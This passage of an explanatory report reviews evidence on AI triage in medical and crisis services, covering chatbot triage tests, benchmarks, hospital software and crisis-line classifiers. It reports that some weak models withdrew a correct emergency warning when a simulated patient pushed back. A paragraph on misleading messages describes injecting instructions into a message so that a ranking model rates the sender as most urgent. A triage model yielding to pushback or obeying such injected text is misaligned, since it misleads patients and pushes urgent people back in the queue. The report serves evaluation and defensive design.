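ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, launched in January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

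The team ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, for 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. Half the vignettes had two acceptable answers, and these results cover only the other half.

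| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The headline error rate of 52% comes from two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In the fuller version of the asthma case, the patient has wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and blood oxygen and lung function are down. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 asthma responses, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made the same mistake in 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. In a separate set of classic emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis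 and a torn aorta), all 128 responses were correct.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT Health showed an alert pointing suicidal users to the 988 line. In Mount Sinai's account, senior author Girish Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they would hurt themselves. The counts are more mixed, with the alert appearing in 16 of 96 responses when the person had identified a method, 23 of 96 when they had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 when the thoughts were passive, such as a wish to be dead.

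All 23 alerts in the middle group came from one scenario, and the study's title for that scenario describes it as passive. With that scenario counted as passive, the alert appeared in 39% of responses about passive thoughts, none about active thoughts without a method, and 17% about active thoughts with one. "Erratic" describes the alerts at least as well as "inverted". In one scenario with an identified method, the alert appeared in all 16 responses, but it never appeared after the researchers added laboratory values and vital signs, which have little to do with whether a person needs a crisis line.

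An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions and that only a limited number of people could use it so far.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In a first study, they wrote their own version of the asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it all 25 times. Two Claude models recommended emergency care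 every time in both formats.

The second study tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants. Two language models read each prose answer and assigned it a letter. The last column covers the four vignettes behind the 52% figure.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
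| Original | Prose | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84% | 21% |

This time prose answers looked worse for emergencies, the opposite of the first study's result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute much of this to how graders converted the prose into a letter. For ketoacidosis, the models typically advised the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", so the graders usually chose the letter for "within 24–48 hours". Every prose answer that counted as undertriage got that letter. The team argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but has since withdrawn this as a general claim.

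The two teams also disagree about whether the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. A physician on the replication team, who labeled a sample of the answers without seeing the graders' letters, did not think so. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that the patient's raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and reduced lung function together indicate impending respiratory failure. That argument is strong for the version of the case that includes these measurements, but much weaker for the version in which the patient reports only symptoms and history, where the correct answer is still the emergency department.

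The replication shows that 52% is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. The figure depends heavily on which cases the researchers included, and sixteen variants of one asthma case add little variety. If the classic emergencies are included, the rate falls to 17% (33 of 192), but that isn't a general rate either. The replication also doesn't clear ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't have access to the product and didn't test the crisis alerts. The six models they tested instead sent every ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department when they had to pick a letter, while ChatGPT Health sometimes didn't, even when given the blood results. The triage and crisis-alert failures were real for the January product, which ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI has since replaced.

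### Tests in which models can ask questions

OpenAI's objection implies that a fair test should let the model ask for the information it needs. Hua and colleagues built CARE-BENCH partly to test this. They turned real consultations into 500 cases that reveal a patient's information in up to three steps, and at each step the model can advise the patient or ask for more. When asking was the right choice, 11 models asked only 19% of the time on average. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on the next action raised this to 33.5%. Most often, the models told the patient to see a doctor, but not urgently.

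Different models given the same instruction made very different errors. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 10% of the situations that called for it, compared with 37% for Gemini Pro. But GPT-5.5 recommended professional care in 57% of the situations where the patient should have looked after themselves or answered more questions first, compared with 15% for Gemini Pro. Neither model is clearly better until a service decides how serious each error is.

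With the instruction, accuracy averaged 58% over all the steps of the public test cases and 74% at the last step, when the model had all the information. The mix of correct answers also changes between steps, so missing information may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that tests based on complete vignettes overstate how well a model will do with a real first message. CARE-BENCH is also limited because the patient's next message is already written, so a model that asks an excellent question gets credit for asking but may never get an answer.

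In *PATIENTAGENTBENCH*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had ten models talk with a simulated patient who could answer their questions, for up to 15 turns in each of 1,200 scenarios. The models could also book appointments, request refills and look up the patient's record. Two language models then graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including triage, and a 3 or higher was a pass. Pass rates varied most for triage, from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8.

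Even weak models reliably escalated clear emergencies, though the weakest sometimes gave a correct warning and then withdrew it when the patient pushed back. The most common mistake was asking too few clinical questions, especially when the patient had an administrative request. For example, when a patient with worsening symptoms and a record of suicidal thoughts asked to change pharmacies, the models often just changed the pharmacy. For a service that ranks requests, a routine first line therefore doesn't justify a low rating if the system has the patient's record and hasn't looked at it.

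These pass rates don't measure sensitivity, because the graders had no fixed correct answer to compare against. They scored how well a model gathered information and chose a level of care, and gave a 4 by default when a conversation offered little to triage. The graders were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also took the top two places overall. Vatanparvar and colleagues hid the models' names from them, but graders can still give higher scores to answers in their own style. On 75 conversations that clinicians also scored, the graders' triage scores were within one point of the clinicians' 84% of the time, while clinicians were within one point of each other 70% of the time. The graders were generally stricter than the clinicians.

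### Psychiatric emergencies

Mental health is a harder test because blood results rarely show how urgent a case is. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes, divided equally among four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. The cases covered psychosis, eating disorders, drug withdrawal and confusion as well as suicide risk. The chatbots received each case as a single message, typically more than 500 words long, that contained all the information they needed.

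The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but cited the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason not to treat the case as an emergency. A triage prompt that mentions only suicide could make this mistake more common. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the 415 responses came from only 28 emergency vignettes and chatbots tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

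Nearly all the other errors, 763 of 786, were ratings that were too urgent. The chatbots did worst on people who needed an assessment within a week, getting only 20% of these cases right, and four chatbots got none right. Fifty clinicians who rated the same vignettes also found the middle levels hard. Two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed 63% of the time on average, and less often at the middle levels than at the extremes. When at least three-quarters of the clinicians called a case an emergency, 8.1% of the chatbots' responses rated it as less urgent.

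When asked how sure they were, the chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a service that sent only low-confidence ratings to a human would have caught none of them.

The chatbots were better at ordering the cases than at naming the right level. They ranked the vignettes by urgency in similar ways, and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Errors in the level matter less for ordering a queue than for giving advice. If a chatbot rates everyone one level too high, the queue stays in the same order, except that the top two levels merge. But if people follow the chatbot's advice, some who could have waited a week will go to an emergency department.

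Misplaced lines between urgency levels are also easier to fix than a poor ranking. For each chatbot, Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a simple rule that converted its usual ratings into more accurate ones. When they applied the rules to new messages about the same patients, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. They didn't test the rules on new patients. A service could fit such a rule to its own reviewed contacts, as long as it sets some people's contacts aside to check whether the rule works on people it wasn't fitted to.

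## What happened when AI triage went into service

A system can rate past cases accurately and still change little once people work with it. Staff may ignore it, or delays may have a cause that ranking can't fix. Studies of systems in daily use can show whether waits and ratings changed, though people who built or sell the systems wrote several of these studies.

### TriageGO in three emergency departments

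TriageGO is software that recommends a triage level to the nurse. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one US health system, before and after each department started using the software.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works. On arrival, the nurse records the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and whether they came by ambulance. From this, the software estimates the probability that the patient will need critical care (defined as intensive care or death in the hospital), emergency surgery, or admission to the hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends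 level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation of the main reasons, and the nurse can overrule it.

After the launch, nurses gave a high-urgency rating to 83.1% of the patients who turned out to need critical care, up from 78.8%, so the share they missed fell by a fifth. They did not get better at spotting patients who needed emergency surgery. The time patients took to reach a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

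The visit counts that Levin and colleagues report show a slightly smaller share of patients at the top two levels, so the system didn't find more people with urgent needs simply by flagging more people.

| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The biggest change was that far fewer patients ended up at level 3, where they typically wait longest. Hospitals often send level 4 and 5 patients to a fast track, where staff can treat them without a bed. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and after adjusting for other factors, the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the software. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from sending people to quicker care rather than from reordering a single queue. Such a gain is consistent with the conservation law because the total amount of work can fall.

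The study had no control group. The launches ran from May 2021 to April 2023, so at least one "before" period included a pandemic winter. Each department's 180 days before and 180 days after also fell in different seasons. Total visits rose by about 7,800 afterward, but visits at levels 4 and 5 rose by more than 12,000, so extra patients with mild problems can't explain the whole shift. There is also a commercial interest, since Levin, who helped develop the method, works for Danaher, whose subsidiary Beckman Coulter sells TriageGO.

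Nurses who often agreed with TriageGO were more accurate than the software, while those who seldom agreed were less accurate. Good nurses would often agree with a fairly good tool even if they never looked at it, so this pattern doesn't show that nurses should follow the software more often. Suppose a tool is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the nurses' mistakes. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it on 74% of questions, and a nurse who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. Because the nurses who often agreed with TriageGO were more accurate than the software alone, they were probably right more often than not when they overruled it.

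Adding nurses' judgment to a model's predictions doesn't always help. Across nearly 50,000 visits to seven Mount Sinai hospitals, researchers compared a model's predictions of which patients would be admitted with those of more than 500 nurses. Combining the two was not significantly more accurate than using the model alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Admission depends partly on patterns that a model can learn from a million past visits. Nurses may have more to add when judging whether the patient in front of them is about to collapse.

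### What the software was worth to the hospitals

Revenue at the three TriageGO departments rose by $15.4 million as visits rose by 9.6%. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if 70% of costs are fixed, such as overnight staffing, but by only $0.9 million if each extra visit costs as much as the existing ones. They measured the revenue but assumed the cost shares and a starting margin of 5.8%.

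The most a hospital should be willing to pay also depends on the cost model. For software that makes a crowded department 5% more efficient, the break-even price is $66.02 a visit under the first model and $4.69 under the second. The first figure is closer to what a hospital manager would care about, but the extra revenue comes from patients and insurers, so that figure doesn't measure a benefit to society.

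Both estimates also depend on the software having made room for the additional patients. If stays get 5% shorter and total hours of care don't change, a department can treat about 5% more people. That accounts for little more than half the increase in visits, so the rest probably has another cause.

Levin and colleagues estimate the break-even price of triage software at $8 a visit in a department with no extra patients to treat, provided the hospital cuts overtime and contract staff to match. As in the earlier example of a text line, a 7% cut in capacity can undo most of what triage gains for urgent people. A hospital that pays for the software by cutting staff should check that waits don't rise again.

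### A randomized trial with ambulances

The best evidence that a risk score can change the order in which people get help comes from two ambulance dispatch centers in Sweden. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied moments when an ambulance became free while at least two patients were waiting. Nurses had already rated all the patients as needing an ambulance without lights and sirens.

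The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on a screen, and in a random half of cases the software marked the one with the highest predicted risk. The risk score combined the chances of four outcomes, such as abnormal findings when the ambulance crew arrived and transport to the hospital with lights and sirens. Whether or not the software had marked a patient, the dispatcher talked to the nurses and chose whom to send the ambulance to.

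The researchers judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Dispatchers sent the ambulance first to the patient with the highest score in 68.3% of cases with the software's advice, compared with 62.5% without it. The researchers counted ties as correct, so choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. With the advice, the dispatchers' advantage over chance nearly doubled, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but they still sent the ambulance to a lower-scoring patient first in 31.7% of cases.

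The result is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues found that filling them in with a different random seed could make the result statistically insignificant. They stopped the trial early so that it could go into a doctoral thesis, which left 1,245 cases to analyze instead of the planned 1,500. The group with advice had more cases than the group without (660 against 585), possibly because some dispatchers repeated the random draw when they didn't get advice.

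Dispatchers chose the software's top patient 80.9% of the time when the screen marked that patient and 54.0% when it didn't. The software's choice was right in an estimated 72.2% of cases. The screen used red for high confidence and orange for low. Dispatchers followed both about equally often, even though the software's choice was right 78.5% of the time at high confidence and 67.4% at low. In an earlier randomized trial, an alert for possible cardiac arrests had no effect, which the researchers attributed to dispatchers not acting on it.

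Even with better compliance in the trial, sending the first ambulance to the patient with the highest score may not have prevented the most harm, because vital signs on arrival measure severity rather than urgency.

### A report of fewer deaths

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger effects at a busy public hospital in Istanbul. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with software from Infermedica, 6,000 with the ESI and 6,000 with the Manchester scale. Complications occurred in 4.4% of patients triaged with Infermedica, 7.2% with the ESI and 10.3% with the Manchester scale. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale.

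It is hard to see how triage could make so much difference, especially since the hospital left out patients who were unstable or needed immediate life-saving treatment. The design is also unclear. Boğa describes a computer drawing patients from all eligible visits in the study period and dividing them among the three systems, but a nurse has to choose a triage system when the patient arrives, not after the period ends. Boğa calls the study both randomized and observational, and defines "recovered" to include patients who died in the emergency department. The ethics approval is dated seven months after data collection ended. Boğa cautions that the study can't establish cause and effect. Until another hospital repeats it with a clear design, the study is too weak to cite as evidence that AI triage saves lives.

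There is little other evidence to compare it with. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found only six eligible studies from 2020 to 2025, and some tested a system's predictions or its help with paperwork.

### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line has ordered its queue by estimated risk since it launched in 2013. Staff first drew up a list of 50 words, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". If any of them appeared in a texter's opening messages, the software highlighted the conversation in orange and moved it to the top. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, published in July 2017, reports that the list flagged messages such as "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed others such as "I am walking towards the bridge".

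The charity counts a texter as at imminent risk if they want to die by suicide, have a specific plan, have the means to carry it out, and intend to do so within 24 hours. This definition is narrow enough to exclude the widower in the opening example, who has thought about dying most days since a funeral.

The second version of the system measured how strongly each word or phrase went with high risk, using a score called pointwise mutual information:

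PMI = log₂ [share of high-risk texters who use the phrase / share of all texters who use it].

Suppose 3% of high-risk texters write "take my life" in their first messages, compared with 0.25% of all texters. The ratio is 12 and the score is about 3.6. A phrase that is equally common in both groups scores zero, and one rarer among high-risk texters gets a negative score. The software could therefore learn that "my friend died by suicide" usually comes from someone grieving. Crisis Text Line took its labels from a survey counselors fill in after each conversation.

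On more than 45,000 new conversations, the second version produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. The charity didn't give the miss rate itself. If the word list had missed 30% of people at imminent risk, for example, the new system would still have missed 26%. Readers can't infer the miss rate from the reported accuracy of 90.2%, because when urgent cases are rare, a system can be that accurate without flagging anyone.

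The third version used a group of neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a night in December 2017 when an Instagram post brought in a record number of texters. One wrote that they had just overdosed on lithium. The software put the message at the top of the queue, a counselor answered within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within an hour. By the charity's account, the system identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and enabled the charity to serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

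It isn't clear whether "high-risk texters" means everyone at high risk or only those the system flagged. If it means only those flagged, about 81% of people at severe imminent risk were both flagged and answered within five minutes (86% of 94%), and the 14% the system didn't flag waited with the other unflagged texters. The charity also didn't give the number of false alarms or the waiting time for everyone else. The neural networks were trained on conversations that counselors had tagged "Suicide", a tag that covers more than imminent risk. Texters who gave up before a counselor answered would have had no tag, so the 86% can't include people who left after the system ranked them too low.

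Swaminathan and colleagues give better figures on waiting for another system, used by Crisis Text Line. The median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3 after the service introduced a machine-learning model. The slowest quarter had waited at least 35 minutes before the change and at least 11 afterward. A version with two classifiers, one for suicide risk and one for self-harm in progress, found 89% of cases. The shorter waits among the slowest quarter are probably the most valuable result, because on a busy night those texters might otherwise be lost. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and staffing and demand may also have changed.

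These figures are all several years old, so they can't show how well the line works in 2026. Some services also keep using older methods after newer ones appear. The youth helpline described in *FAIIR* (2024) was still using a word list owned by Crisis Text Line, years after that charity had explained why it abandoned its own list.

### CMD-1 and the nine-hour inbox

Patients at Cerebral, the telehealth company whose phrase list an earlier section described, could send chat messages about anything from a prescription to a suicide plan, and a message about a suicide plan might go unread for hours. Swaminathan and colleagues built Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1) to find such messages and pass them to the company's crisis specialists.

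Every ten minutes, a program collects the new messages and keeps only those that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases. A classifier then scores each remaining message based on the one- to five-word phrases in it. If the score passes the cutoff, the program posts the message to the specialists' channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a link to the patient's record. The specialists click a button to mark each post as appropriate or not, and the developers can use these labels to retrain the classifier.

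The team tested CMD-1 first on older messages and then on every patient message from October 2022.

| | Older messages | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 0.5% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 98% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

CMD-1 did much better in service than in development, though systems usually do worse. A likely reason is that many of the harmless messages in the first test came from patients in the week before a crisis, and these are harder to tell apart from crisis messages than a thank-you note is.

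The specificity of 97% appears to cover only messages that passed the phrase list. The paper's other figures imply a specificity of about 99.7% across all messages. They also imply that CMD-1 posted around 780 messages that month, or 25 a day, of which about nine were false alarms. A small team could easily read 25 messages a day.

The sensitivity is less certain, because Cerebral counted a crisis as missed only if another staff member noticed it and told the specialists. It assumed all other unflagged messages were harmless, and nobody checked a random sample of them. If the phrase list also filtered out 5% of crises, as the paper's table implies, the sensitivity of the whole system was about 93%.

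To choose the cutoff, the team asked six people, including clinicians, managers and data scientists, how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion, they settled on 20. With well-calibrated probabilities, the cutoff would be 1/21, or 4.8%, under the rule from the earlier section. But the team chose 1%, because that gave the lowest total error on its own data when a missed crisis counted as much as 20 false alarms. In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan argues that the people who will use a system should choose its cutoff, rather than those who build it.

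However, the cutoff in service was probably not 1%. The paper gives a median score of 1.9% for harmless messages in October. If that figure is right, more than half of the harmless messages that reached the classifier scored above 1%, and a 1% cutoff would have sent the specialists thousands of false alarms instead of fewer than 300. A service that wants to copy CMD-1 should set the cutoff using its own messages.

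Before CMD-1, Cerebral took over nine hours on average to respond to chat messages. In October 2022, with CMD-1 in use, the daily median time from a patient sending a crisis message to a specialist triaging it was 8 to 13 minutes.

These numbers aren't directly comparable because the first is an average for chat messages in general and the second is a median for messages that CMD-1 found. If a company answers nine messages in 10 minutes and the tenth after 90 hours, the average is more than nine hours but the median is 10 minutes. Cerebral's response to crises almost certainly got much faster, but these figures can't show by how much.

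Ranking also had little to do with it. Once CMD-1 posted a message, a specialist typically dealt with it within a minute, so there was hardly ever a queue to put in order. Nearly all the remaining delay came before the post, partly because the program ran only every ten minutes. Running it every minute would probably have saved more time than any improvement to the classifier.

The change at Cerebral was that someone began watching the inbox around the clock. The classifier made this practical by reducing the number of messages to read from about 3,300 a day to 25. A clinic with a similar backlog should therefore first find out how long messages go unread. If nobody checks them overnight, even a perfect ranking will leave an urgent message waiting until morning.

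### Peer support and Shout

AI can also help staff who are already in the conversation. Supportiv, a US company, runs small group chats with a trained moderator always present. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues analyzed 169,181 of these chats from 2024 in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026). When a user showed active suicidal thoughts, the software detected them before the moderator 81% of the time. Moderators followed up an average of 71 seconds after an alert.

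The moderator asks directly whether the person wants to kill themselves right now. If the person says yes, or can't confirm that they are safe, the screen switches to a list of crisis services they can contact with one click. This happened to 5,472 users. All the researchers work or used to work for Supportiv. The moderators might have noticed most of these people a little later without the AI's help. The list is also only an offer of help, and the person may close it. The direct question is still a good safeguard, because a user flagged by mistake only has to answer a question and isn't visited by the police.

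Shout, a UK text line, has used language models to study conversations after they end. In *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognize the stages of a conversation and to estimate who uses the service, since fewer than 14% of texters had filled in the survey. These models can help a charity train its volunteers, but they weren't designed to order a queue. The team removed very long conversations, which at Shout typically involve very high risk, so a triage system trained on the same data would be trained without many of the most urgent cases.

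### When a chatbot infers a crisis

About 1.2 million people worldwide discuss suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT each week, according to a figure that Shukla and colleagues cite. The US 988 line received about 157,000 calls, texts and chats a week in September 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but many people evidently tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts without contacting a crisis line. Some of them tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

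When a chatbot detects a possible crisis, it can give the user the number of a crisis line. The company can also switch the conversation to a model that handles distress better, have an employee read it, or alert someone the user has chosen. The first two responses can happen for everyone at once, but human review can't. If employees spent five minutes on each of 1.2 million people a week, the company would need 2,500 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms. With fewer reviewers, it would have a queue and face the same questions about ranking as a crisis line.

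Alerting a friend or relative needs fewer staff, but the user must have chosen that person in advance. In 2026, OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that lets users name a trusted person for it to contact if they are in distress. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis. Even a good detector can't make up for low uptake. If 5% of people at risk had named a contact and the system recognized 80% of crises, it would alert someone in only 4% of crises.

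Most people in crisis will therefore get only what the chatbot writes. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages, listed what a good reply to each should contain, and weighted each item. Three language models judged whether the replies met these criteria. The table gives the weighted share of criteria met, with the best model chosen separately for each row.

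| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to specific help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models rarely wrote anything harmful, and they were better at recognizing a crisis than at acting on it. Of the replies that met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, 35.3% missed at least one of the recommended steps toward help. The figure was 15.9% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the model with the highest overall score.

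The 35% includes replies that gave a general helpline when the clinician had asked for a specialized one, so it overstates how many people got no referral. Among the conversations that fell short, 18% had no route to human help in the last reply, and 5.5% had none anywhere. Those are about 6% and 2% of the conversations in which the model had recognized the crisis. On a popular chatbot, 2% is still a lot of people.

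Rein and colleagues tested models given a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, rather than the apps people use. An app may add a crisis banner that the model doesn't control, though the alerts in the ChatGPT Health test were erratic. The users' messages were fixed in advance, so they didn't change in response to what the model wrote. Scores depended partly on the length of the reply, and a longer reply that meets more criteria may be harder for a distressed person to read. The judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, so the scoring is probably sound.

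GeekWire reports that Mpathic, a startup that tests models for AI companies, also found that leading models often noticed distress but didn't respond in a way a clinician would consider adequate. Since Muse Spark 1.2 did much better than most models, the typical failure to refer people is largely due to how companies train and instruct their models. A company could reduce this failure without improving detection, for instance by using software to add the right local crisis number whenever the model recognizes a crisis.

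### Deaths, and the people who were moved back

These studies measured how staff rated people, how long people waited, and what a chatbot replied. Only the Istanbul study reports fewer deaths, but its design is too unclear for that finding to be reliable. The results for the crisis services don't show whether faster answers prevented suicides.

One reason is that deaths are so rare that studies of them must be very large. Suppose 2% of patients die and better triage would prevent one death in ten. A trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in 1,000 people who contact a crisis line would otherwise die by suicide within a month, detecting the same relative improvement would take about 1.5 million people per group. A crisis line would also have to find out what happened to people who texted anonymously.

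Harm to people moved back in the queue is much easier to study, yet there is hardly any evidence on it. Crisis Text Line reported wait times for high-risk texters but not for the others. In the Swedish trial, the patient who got the first ambulance waited a median of 29 minutes with the software's advice and 32 without it, while the median for all patients was 45 minutes in both groups. The equal medians are reassuring, but they don't show whether a few people waited much longer. The TriageGO economic evaluation left out the 3,925 patients who went home before staff decided what to do with them. If lower ratings made some people give up waiting, they would be in that group.

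A service can investigate this with records it already has. It can compare the longest waits of unflagged people before and after the launch, count how many of them left, and contact some of those who did. It could also switch the ranking on and off at random between shifts for the first few months, as long as staff can still put an obvious emergency first. This would spread busy and quiet nights across shifts with and without the ranking, which would remove the main weakness of the before-and-after comparisons.

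## Testing for people who overstate or understate their need

Once people know that a service ranks them by what they write, some will write differently. A person who wants a quicker answer may exaggerate a problem, and a person who fears a hospital admission may play it down. An audit of old messages can't measure either reaction if the senders didn't know about the ranking.

### How a message can mislead

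Someone who reports chest pain they don't have is faking. Someone in a panic attack who writes that they are dying is wrong but sincere. Others use coached wording, after a friend, a forum or a chatbot has told them which details get attention. BJGP Life's *Post Turing clinical relationships*, an opinion piece on a British site for family doctors, discusses how AI may shape the way patients frame their concerns before a consultation. Coaching can be useful, since it may bring out a symptom the person would have left out.

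A message can also contain text meant for the ranking model, such as an instruction to rate the sender as most urgent. This sometimes works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one stream of text and may follow both. If the model compares messages in pairs, a line in one message could also lower the other's rank. Many people instead understate their need by leaving out the worst symptom, or by mentioning it and adding that it's probably nothing.

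A false alarm isn't evidence of faking. In the earlier text-line example, nobody lies, yet 9 of every 17 flags are wrong. Some false alarms come from the software. For *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021) interviewed patients and staff at English practices that used online request forms. At one practice, the triage algorithm raised safeguarding alerts about people who had written in the middle of the night that their mood was a bit low.

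The wording of a question can also cause false alarms. A COVID-19 self-assessment tool asked users whether their symptoms were getting worse quickly, to find people who might need a hospital. *Application of a Web-based Self-assessment Triage Tool During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that about as many said yes as no, so it is likely that many misunderstood the question. The tool may have needlessly told some of them to call the emergency number.

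The review *Electronic Symptom Reporting Between Patient and Provider* notes that people report more symptoms, and more serious ones, through a computer than face to face or by phone. They may be more candid on a computer. Reported severity can therefore rise when a service moves from phone calls to text, even if nobody is exaggerating.

Even if some people do fake urgency, most false alarms may come from honest people. Suppose 2% of the non-urgent people on the text line deliberately exaggerate, and the system flags all of them along with 10% of the other non-urgent people. Out of every 100 people on the line, the system would then wrongly flag about 11, fewer than two of whom had exaggerated. A service that punished everyone it wrongly flagged would punish about five honest people for each dishonest one.

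### What exaggerating and minimizing do to the queue

The table applies the earlier waiting-time formulas to the text line, where one person in ten has an urgent need. The first row is the original system.

| Whom the system flags | Wait, flagged | Wait, unflagged | Mean wait, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of urgent people, 10% of others | 11 min | 106 min | 30 min |
| 80% of urgent people, 50% of others | 17 min | 172 min | 48 min |
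| 80% of urgent people, 80% of others | 32 min | 321 min | 90 min |
| Everyone | 90 min | – | 90 min |
| 60% of urgent people, 10% of others | 10 min | 104 min | 48 min |

If half of the non-urgent people exaggerate enough to be flagged as urgent, the average wait for urgent people rises from 30 minutes to 48. If everyone is flagged, the line goes back to first come, first served. If every non-urgent person is flagged but a fifth of the urgent people are not, the unflagged urgent people wait almost 13 hours, which is longer than they would wait under first come, first served.

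Exaggeration also gives honest people more reason to exaggerate. In the original system, a flag saves a non-urgent person 95 minutes, but once half of the non-urgent people have one, it saves 155.

In the last row, two more of the ten urgent people in every 100 play down their danger and lose their flags. The average urgent wait rises to 48 minutes, the same as when 36 more non-urgent people gain a flag. The service should therefore test first for people who understate their need.

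### Services where a claim of urgency pays

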